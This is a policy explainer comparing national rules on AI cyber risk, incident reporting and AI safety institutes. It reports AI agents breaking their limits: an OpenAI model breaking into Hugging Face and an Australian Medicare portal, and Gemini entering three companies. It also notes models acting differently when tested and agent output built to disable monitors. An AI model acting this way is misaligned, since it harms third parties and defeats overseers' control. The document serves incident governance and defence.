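Several agencies share responsibility for American AI planning. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, gave most of the work to existing agencies. It proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where infrastructure operators would exchange warnings about AI threats. Under the plan, officials would also add AI to the playbooks that federal incident responders follow, and NIST's testing centre, now called CAISI, would look for national security risks in frontier models. NIST and partner agencies published practices for AI incidents in October 2026.

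The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work further. CISA protects civilian federal networks, while the director of the NSA decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real and helps get patches to users. Without coordination, several companies could use AI models to search the same open-source library and send its only volunteer maintainer separate reports of the same flaw.

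Very little of this binds private companies. CISA's directives under the order apply to federal agencies. Some industries, such as electricity, have their own mandatory cybersecurity rules, and a 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance before a developer releases a model.

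The order promises operators easier access to security tools and, where appropriate, to the strongest models. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should benefit. But an executive order cannot create new funding, so the help depends on money Congress has already approved or approves later.

### Voluntary tests of hacking ability

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that they had met the deadline.

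Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA decides, using classified benchmarks. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to a first group of trusted partners, which the government helps choose. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

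Officials may build on tests that NIST's centre already runs. The centre has separate voluntary agreements with major developers to check for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). When the new framework was finished, the White House was discussing it with staff from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It had not confirmed that any of them would take part, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*.

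Critics of voluntary testing argue that a company that can refuse a test can also dictate the test's terms. The best evidence for this concerns private evaluators, who have less leverage than the NSA. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, got four working days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require outside tests and specify how extensive they must be.

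By that standard, the government's 30 days are about right, since they include roughly 21 working days, compared with ten in the 14 days that some in industry wanted. But 30 days is a maximum, and more time would not solve every problem. Evaluators also told NPR that test results may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere, and that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

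The framework has a gap too, because it sets the access period by counting back from a planned release. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the timetable would not have prompted the company to ask for an assessment.

Supporters can answer that officials had a framework ready in two months, much faster than Congress usually passes a law, and that voluntary rules often become hard to avoid in practice. A commentator told CPO Magazine that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary in many settings, but that companies come under pressure to follow it when buyers, auditors and insurers expect it. This pressure may be weaker for frontier models because few companies sell them, so a buyer who insists on a test has few alternatives if the seller refuses.

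### The House report on Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are worried about American companies' dependence on Chinese AI. In April 2026 they began investigating companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes their July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, in which they accepted that such models can be capable, cheaper and easier to customise.

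The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* says that the chairs' report of 20 November called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Congress or the agencies would have to adopt these recommendations for them to take effect.

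The chairs' concern is reasonable, because a backdoor in a model is very hard to find by testing. But a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines need not send data to China, and the developer cannot cut off its access. In July, Hugging Face's investigators fell back on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a ban took effect before good American substitutes existed, a hospital's security team could lose that option in an emergency.

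### The United Kingdom: a Bill still in Parliament

Britain's main measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Until it passes, regulations from 2018 apply. The compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki does not expect the new duties to take practical effect until about 2028, because the government still has to consult on them and write detailed rules.

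The existing regulations cover operators in health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, as well as cloud providers and some other online services. The Bill adds larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, and most large data centres. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, regulators could also designate a supplier as critical if disruption to its goods or services would probably significantly affect the economy or daily life.

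So the Bill could apply to an AI supplier, though it does not regulate AI developers as a class. If the hospital with the scheduling agent were in Britain, the agent's vendor might count as a managed service provider or a cloud provider. A regulator might also designate the developer of the underlying model as a critical supplier. This designation would be hard to justify if only one hospital relied on the model, and much easier if hundreds did.

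After the summer's break-ins, UK ministers added a clause about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that they tabled it on 19 October and plan to follow it with consultation and more detailed legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would be voluntary for companies. An MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her with one.

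Both descriptions could be correct if the powers are wide but few events trigger them. Neither mentions a duty on developers to submit models for testing before release. The clause only partly addresses an earlier criticism from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. A week before the clause appeared, she criticised the government's plans for placing "no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

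Responsibility in Britain is also divided. The culture and digital department sponsors the Bill, separate regulators enforce the rules in each sector, and the prime minister is to chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience to reduce the fragmentation, but that the government has resisted the idea.

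### How AISI and the NCSC divide the work

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), says that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, who test what frontier models can do and whether their safeguards work. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps the organisations that models might harm, advising operators and assisting them during attacks. Under the Bill, it would receive incident reports alongside the regulators.

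The NCSC also influences operators through its Cyber Assessment Framework, a checklist of good practice. In November financial regulators proposed making the framework a key benchmark for supervising banks and insurers. They planned no new rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026).

Neither AISI nor the NCSC fully covers incidents in which an AI agent causes serious harm by itself. AISI knows most about why the model misbehaved, and the NCSC knows how to help the victim. In October, Narayan said the government was still developing plans for such incidents with both bodies.

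AISI negotiates for access to models, and Narayan credited talks with the developers and the US government for its continued access to the most powerful ones before release. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues that a legal right to test could be "counterproductive" because Britain might lose access to models developed abroad, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. That is possible, though developers would also have to weigh the loss of British customers. The EU has had compulsory powers since August, so its experience will give some evidence of whether developers withhold models in response.

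So far, British operators have received more direct help than legal change. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 participating government departments, and announced an extension. The October budget added £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A further £90 million is meant to help smaller businesses use the NCSC's services, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. The government also plans to ban public bodies and infrastructure providers from paying ransoms. A hospital without working backups would then have no quick way to restore its systems, so recovery plans would matter more.

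### Singapore: strict duties on operators, advice on AI

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) oversees critical computer systems in 11 sectors, including health care, energy, water and banking. The Cybersecurity Act of 2018 requires the systems' owners to report incidents, assess risks every year and commission an audit at least every two years. CSA also runs a national crisis exercise for all 11 sectors.

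Under a 2024 amendment, the provider of an essential service that runs on someone else's computers remains responsible and must obtain legally binding commitments from the supplier, for instance to report incidents. If CSA applied this to the hospital's scheduling system, the hospital could tell its vendor that the law required such terms, which would give it more bargaining power than an EU hospital has under NIS 2.

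Singapore's guidance on AI is voluntary. The country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024 and consulted on an addendum about agents in October 2025. The draft advises organisations to map an agent's workflow step by step and look for risks at each point. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, published a governance framework for AI agents. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions before deployment and making specific people accountable for the agent.

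Much of Singapore's testing focuses on applications that local organisations build with other companies' models. The country's AI safety institute draws on a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. In 2025 a government-backed pilot paired organisations deploying generative AI with specialist testers. Testing an application may be more useful to a hospital than testing a frontier model, because trying a scheduling agent with real rosters can reveal mistakes that a general test would miss. But application tests give little warning of what the next American model will be able to do.

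Singapore also plans for failures that are not caused by attacks. In October 2023 a cooling fault at a data centre disrupted two banks and stopped about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions. IMDA issued resilience guidelines for cloud services and data centres in February 2025.

### Japan, Australia and China

Japan regulates AI more lightly than cyber defence. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 created a headquarters led by the prime minister and lets the government investigate problems and advise companies, but has no penalties. A cyber defence law passed the same month requires operators of important infrastructure to report intrusions. In serious cases, it allows the police and the military to disable computers that attackers are using. The government planned to bring the law fully into force by 2027. Japan's AI safety institute supports operators mainly with guidance, including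 on incident response.

Australia requires many infrastructure operators to maintain risk-management programmes, and the Australian Signals Directorate gives them technical advice. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies largely on existing laws instead of the mandatory AI guardrails it had considered. The government also funded a new AI safety institute. According to The Straits Times, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training. Australia's rules for operators can limit the damage from such an attack but cannot prevent mistakes by an American developer.

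China relies more on state approval. Since 2023, developers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Standards that broad should cover training and internal testing, the stage at which the summer's agents escaped. Their effect will depend on whether the government makes them mandatory or only recommended, since Chinese standards can be either.

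### The approaches compared

| Country | Who is in charge | What is binding | Who tests frontier models | Help for operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House, NSA, CISA and Treasury | Orders to federal agencies, plus some sector and state laws | NSA and CAISSI, with developers' consent | Security tools and a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, NCSC and sector regulators | 2018 regulations, with the new Bill pending | AISI, with developers' consent | NCSC services and AI-assisted repair in government |
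| Singapore | CSA, with IMDA on AI | Cybersecurity Act; AI guidance is voluntary | Its institute, though much national testing concerns applications | Exercises, guidance and application testing |
| Japan | Prime minister's AI headquarters and a national cyber office | Cyber duties for infrastructure; no penalties in the AI law | Its institute develops methods and guidance | Guidance on evaluation and incidents |
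| Australia | Home Affairs and the Signals Directorate | Infrastructure law | A new institute | Technical advice |
| China | Cyberspace and planning authorities | Assessment and registration of many public AI services | Developers, under state rules | Safety standards, still to come |

There is no good evidence that any of these approaches leads to better outcomes than the others. The American framework dates from August 2026, the British Bill is not in force, and China has yet to set its new standards. The British pilots did useful work in finding 1,352 vulnerabilities in government code, but the number of attacks this prevented is unknown. To find out, officials would have to compare break-ins or hours of lost service in the participating departments with those in similar departments that did not take part.

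Attack counts also don't reliably show which country is more secure. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Attackers may have become more active, or victims may have become better at recognising AI and more willing to report it. A country with strict reporting rules can therefore look less secure than one without them. Hours of lost service would be a fairer measure, provided that governments recorded them in the same way.

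## How is an AI incident handled, and who has to be told?

Governments cannot compare AI incidents until they agree on what counts as one. The United States offered a definition on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while an organisation trains or tests AI agents. Legal duties to report incidents come mostly from cybersecurity laws, and several apply only above a threshold of harm that the agents that escaped that summer did not reach.

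### Control incidents and near misses

The agencies define a control incident as an incident in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, either to define the task or to keep people in charge of it. The limits can be implicit, so an agent that emails strangers may breach them even if nobody told it not to. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to National Law Review, the agencies' examples of control incidents outside cybersecurity include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways and making unauthorised payments.

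"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, which excludes prompt injection and harm from a deliberately planted backdoor.

This makes practical sense because the repairs differ. After a prompt injection, responders look for the attacker's text and how it reached the agent. An agent that broke its limits without such an attack may do so again even when its input contains no malicious text.

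Responders may not know at first whether an attacker caused the incident or the model acted on its own, and failing to find a hidden instruction does not prove that there was none. A sensible team would prepare for both possibilities for the first few hours. The developer also has a reason to look hard for an attacker, since the incident reflects worst on its model if there wasn't one.

Some of the agents that misbehaved in the summer were following messages left by other agents, which makes the definition awkward to apply. It refers to "one or more" agents, so it seems best to treat such a group as a single source. Otherwise, only the agent that wrote the first message would count as having acted without instructions.

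### From preparation to reporting

The ten practices fall into five phases. To prepare, an organisation gives its agents only the access their tasks need, runs them on disposable machines, and limits them to a short list of network addresses. It should expect agents to find any mistake in this setup. It also needs a fast way to stop the agents, and its senior leaders should approve the risk before a run starts.

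Staff detect trouble by monitoring the model's reasoning, the software around it, the host machine and the network. They also plant canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. The agencies want organisations to test their own monitors by attacking them, because an agent's output might contain something designed to disable the system reading it.

When something goes wrong, the organisation shuts down the agents involved, pauses similar ones and cancels any credentials they obtained. It keeps the model's weights, the logs and records of any actions that its controls blocked. People should verify the important facts, and any AI that helps them should come from a different model family than the one involved in the incident.

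Recovery means rebuilding from verified copies and replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. Such a replay might have exposed the remaining gaps before OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Incidents during training need extra care because a clumsy correction could reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect.

Reporting continues throughout the response. The organisation notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those used only as stepping stones to the final target. It makes any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tells CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. The agencies also want it to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

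This guidance is mainly for developers and testers, and the victims of their agents need something different. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half affected outsiders that were not training or testing an agent at the time. The executive also objects that the recommended monitoring omits accounts and access tokens, which are often all that a victim can see of someone else's agent. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this argument, but a hospital reading the ten practices would find little on what to do when someone else's agent reaches its systems.

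### Classifying the hospital's three incidents

US federal law defines a cyber incident as an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems without lawful authority, or that violates security rules. A control incident is instead defined by what the AI agent did and who told it to, so one event can meet both definitions.

| What happens at the hospital | Cyber incident? | Control incident? |
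|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a hidden instruction and sends out patient files | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| An outsider uses another AI model to trick a clerk and lock the records | Yes | No |
| The agent uses a password it found to change the intensive care roster | Yes | Yes |
| The agent, within its permissions, allows too little time for operations | Usually not | No |

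The roster change belongs in both columns because the agent altered a system it was not authorized to access. The security team can treat it as an intrusion, but has to remember that the agent is a product the hospital bought and may still be running.

The last row is a new case that fits neither definition. Nobody broke in and the agent stayed within its task, yet patients missed their operations. Under the scheme Raunak and Cihon proposed in May, this would be a malfunction. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a separate part of its main incident-response guide for such cases, and another for attacks on AI.

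American planning for AI incidents first focused on attacks on AI systems. In June 2024 CISA held its first AI incident exercise, which brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft site in Virginia. Under the definition they used, quoted by SecurityWeek, an AI incident had to threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or the systems and data connected with it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise that September, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It explains what companies can voluntarily share about attacks on AI systems and what CISA will do with the information, and it focuses less on agents that break their limits without an attacker.

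### Who must report, and how fast?

Most binding rules apply to operators of vital services. A smaller and newer group applies to AI developers.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS 2 | Operator tells the CSIRT or national authority | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU: data protection law (GDPR) | Holder of the data tells the data protection authority | Breach of personal data, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
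| EU: DORA | Financial firm tells its supervisor | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Manufacturer tells a CSIRT and ENISA | Flaw under active attack, or severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours |
| EU: AI Act, most advanced models | Developer tells the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
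| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Provider tells the national market authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California: SB 53 | Frontier developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer tells the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
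| United Kingdom: 2018 regulations | Operator tells its sector regulator | Significant effect on the service | 72 hours; the pending Bill adds a first notice in 24 |
| Australia: infrastructure law | Operator tells the Signals Directorate | Cyber incident | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 |
| Singapore: Cybersecurity Act | Owner of a critical system tells CSA | Cyber incident affecting the system | 2 hours |
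| China: incident reporting measures | Operator of critical infrastructure tells its sector authority and the police | Serious network incident | 1 hour |

The deadlines are not directly comparable because they run from different events. A bank has four hours from deciding that an incident is major, while a Californian developer has 15 days from discovering one. The 2026 survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found the same problem and reports that many of the time limits come from older laws for particular industries.

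In the United States, a 2022 federal law will require infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA's rule implementing the law takes effect. The October practices add no duties. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on incident reporting by frontier developers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident under the law. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for dangers such as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over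 a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

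California said that the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt, fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models that bypass a third party's security (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). New York has adopted California's definition, so its shorter deadline will not make incidents like this one reportable.

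The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends mostly on harm that has already happened, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the AI rules in the twenty-jurisdiction survey requires near misses to be reported. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, the quickest way for the AI Office to learn of a near miss is through an update to the developer's safety documents. The developer has to make that update only if it has reasonable grounds to think the event seriously undermines its earlier case for the model's safety.

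Suppose the hospital with the scheduling agent is in the EU, and the agent has just moved the intensive care nurses. The hospital must warn its CSIRT within 24 hours if the change caused or could have caused severe disruption. If the agent also exposed patient records, the hospital must then notify the data protection authority. The vendor has no duty to report under the AI Act unless the agent is a high-risk system, and the model's developer probably has none unless a patient came to serious harm. The hospital therefore has the tightest legal deadline, even though it knows less than the vendor or the developer about why the agent moved the nurses. It can partly correct this through its contracts, and participants in NIST's May workshop called for stronger terms on incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

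### When the victim is in another country

In the EU, if a significant incident affects two or more member states, the authority that learns of it must inform the other affected states and ENISA. None of the non-European rules in the table requires a government that receives a report to tell a foreign government. SB 53, for example, lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but makes no provision for other countries.

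On 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI safety institute heard about the breach a week after that.

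The prime minister's office learned of the breach roughly 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took 84 of those days to notify the Australian government, which took another nine to inform the office. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company's reporting framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It is reasonable to delay publication while the victim's system is still open to attack, but this does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

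A strict reporting deadline for operators would not have helped, because it starts only when the operator learns of the incident, and here the only people who knew worked for a company in another country. Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, the Mitiga executive notes in TechRadar, so Australia would have had about six days left to save them. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, and logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted by then.

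Other governments will probably want the same information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, predicts that many will ask for reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. If each government designs its own form, a developer whose agent enters systems in ten countries will have to report the same event on ten different forms.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the system involved, the harm and the people affected, but only some are mandatory. Governments that build these criteria into their own forms can compare or exchange cases. Using the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't require anyone to send reports abroad. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it relies on news stories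 and so misses incidents that companies keep private.

The OECD's terms for AI incidents differ from the American ones. The OECD calls an event an incident if it led to harm and a hazard if it plausibly could have, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains. An agent in AISI's July tests tried and failed to slip malicious code into an open-source project, which was a control incident in American terms but a hazard in the OECD's. A shared database would have to record what happened separately from what harm resulted, or the two systems would count the same event differently. The Eurasia Review article proposes a short record of the agent's assignment and tools, the action that went beyond them, the evidence, how the incident was contained, its effect on others and the conditions for restarting.

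At the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. The company heads present agreed on the need but made different proposals, according to Xinhua. Altman asked for accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed notifications for incidents significant to global security, which would probably leave out the Medicare breach. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents did. Rival governments would more easily accept a notification system as narrow as Amodei's. Defenders would learn far more from the full records Delangue wants, though these might contain working attack methods and victims' data.

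### Objections to wider reporting

Companies fear, with reason, that a report will become evidence against them. Australia responded to OpenAI's email by examining whether the company had committed a crime. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise organisations to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay legally protected. A company that shares those findings with a victim or a foreign regulator may lose that protection, so its lawyers will tend to argue against sharing them.

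Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that, under international rules, investigators examine serious near misses as well as crashes, and that they do so to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which is not their regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The international rules also require the country where a serious incident happens to notify the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the country of its operator.

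The comparison with aviation has limits. Removing a pilot's name from a report to NASA hides who filed it because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of AI developers, so anyone in the industry could guess which one had filed an "anonymous" report. With AI, the warning also often has to travel the other way, from the developer's country to the country of a victim who hasn't noticed the incident.

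Governments can legally protect companies that report incidents without creating an aviation-style agency. Under NIS 2, notifying the authorities already does not by itself increase a company's liability. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies can report without fear of a penalty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses. Such protection should cover the act of reporting but not the damage itself, so that a careless developer can't escape liability for a break-in by reporting it.

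Over-reporting is a more practical worry. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million counted as a near miss, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and a small state office would struggle to read them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which gives the view of an industry body, warns against deadlines too short for proper analysis. It also warns against rules that could make a company accidentally trigger a duty to report by sharing a technical finding.

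Cybersecurity law already addresses the deadline problem by allowing organisations to report in stages. Under NIS 2, a first warning needs to include little more than the fact that an incident happened and whether it looks malicious or could affect other countries. The analysis can follow weeks later. OpenAI could have sent Australia such a warning in August and continued validating the facts afterwards. Banking offers a better model than aviation for handling large numbers of near misses. International banking standards treat near misses as data for managing risk, and some financial rules require firms to look for common causes across their incidents. An AI developer could likewise log minor near misses, report the totals and patterns, and send individual reports only when an agent reached somebody else's system or came close to doing so.

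The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because a detailed report on how an agent broke in also helps the next attacker. Authorities can publish a summary and keep the technical account confidential. California, for instance, restricts access to reports about developers' internal use of frontier models to staff who need to see them. But a foreign government that wants to protect its own hospitals will often need the technical account, which it can get only from someone willing to trust it.

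## What is the international network of AI safety institutes, and what is it for?

The Network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links the AI safety institutes of nine countries and the European Union. It mostly works out how to test AI models well. It cannot give orders to developers or to its own members, and handling incidents is not among its published aims. However, a foreign government can use a technical account of an AI incident only if it has people who understand the account, and many of those people work in AI safety institutes.

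### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, governments issued the Seoul Statement of Intent, the Network's founding document. They wanted to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety" and suggested that institutes might coordinate research, share information and develop tests together, but they set no specific goals. Germany and Italy also signed, but when the US government confirmed the initial members that September, the last place went to Kenya, so Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

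The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, in a meeting chaired by the United States. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists three subjects for the meeting: testing general-purpose models, assessing the risks of advanced AI, and dealing with synthetic content (AI-generated text, pictures and sound). Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The members presented their first joint test of a model. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but these principles gave assessors little practical guidance.

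The political climate then changed. The US institute took no part in the Paris AI summit of February 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and by that summer Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The Network also dropped the word from its name after a meeting in San Diego that December. Britain became the Network's coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced.

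In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus about evaluations and five open questions. In July they met again in Seoul, alongside a major machine-learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network completed its first best practice document at the same time.

### Ten members with unequal powers

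The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. When CSIS compared their AI safety bodies in 2024, only the EU's AI Office had a regulatory role. It still has the strongest powers, since it can now order a developer to let it inspect a model.

South Korea founded its AI safety institute in November 2024, and its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis for studying AI risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that companies can be fined for refusing government inspections, though the ministry in charge has promised a one-year grace period. These inspection rules do not make the institute an inspector. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) urged lawmakers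 to authorise the institute to evaluate systems already in use, which suggests that the original Act did not clearly do so.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a British regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister has not ruled out a law on testing before release.

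Funding is just as uneven. In 2024, members' annual budgets were typically around $10 million, while Britain was spending about £50 million a year. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. The US centre's budget was still roughly $10 million in 2026, according to LawAI (2026). A shared method spares smaller members from working out every testing procedure themselves, but they still need staff to run the tests.

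The Seoul Statement set no voting rules, so CSIS concluded that members would either work by consensus or opt in individually. In practice, a joint publication needs wording that both the EU's regulator and an American government hostile to foreign regulation can accept.

### What changed along with the name

The Network set out its original aims in its *Mission Statement* (2024). Its current aims appear in the announcement of its new name and in its 2026 publications.

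| | Mission statement, November 2024 | Statements since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | A common understanding of AI safety risks and how to reduce them | Recognised ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do |
| Research | Study risks and capabilities, and share relevant results | Strengthen the science behind evaluations |
| Testing | Develop common practices, perhaps test jointly and share national results | Write best practices, starting with advice for outside evaluators |
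| Guidance | Find shared approaches to matters such as interpreting tests | The first document leaves interpretation out |
| Inclusion | Actively engage countries at all levels of development | Consider different languages and cultures when testing |
| Reason given | Minimise harm and spread the benefits of AI | Build the trust that people need to adopt AI |

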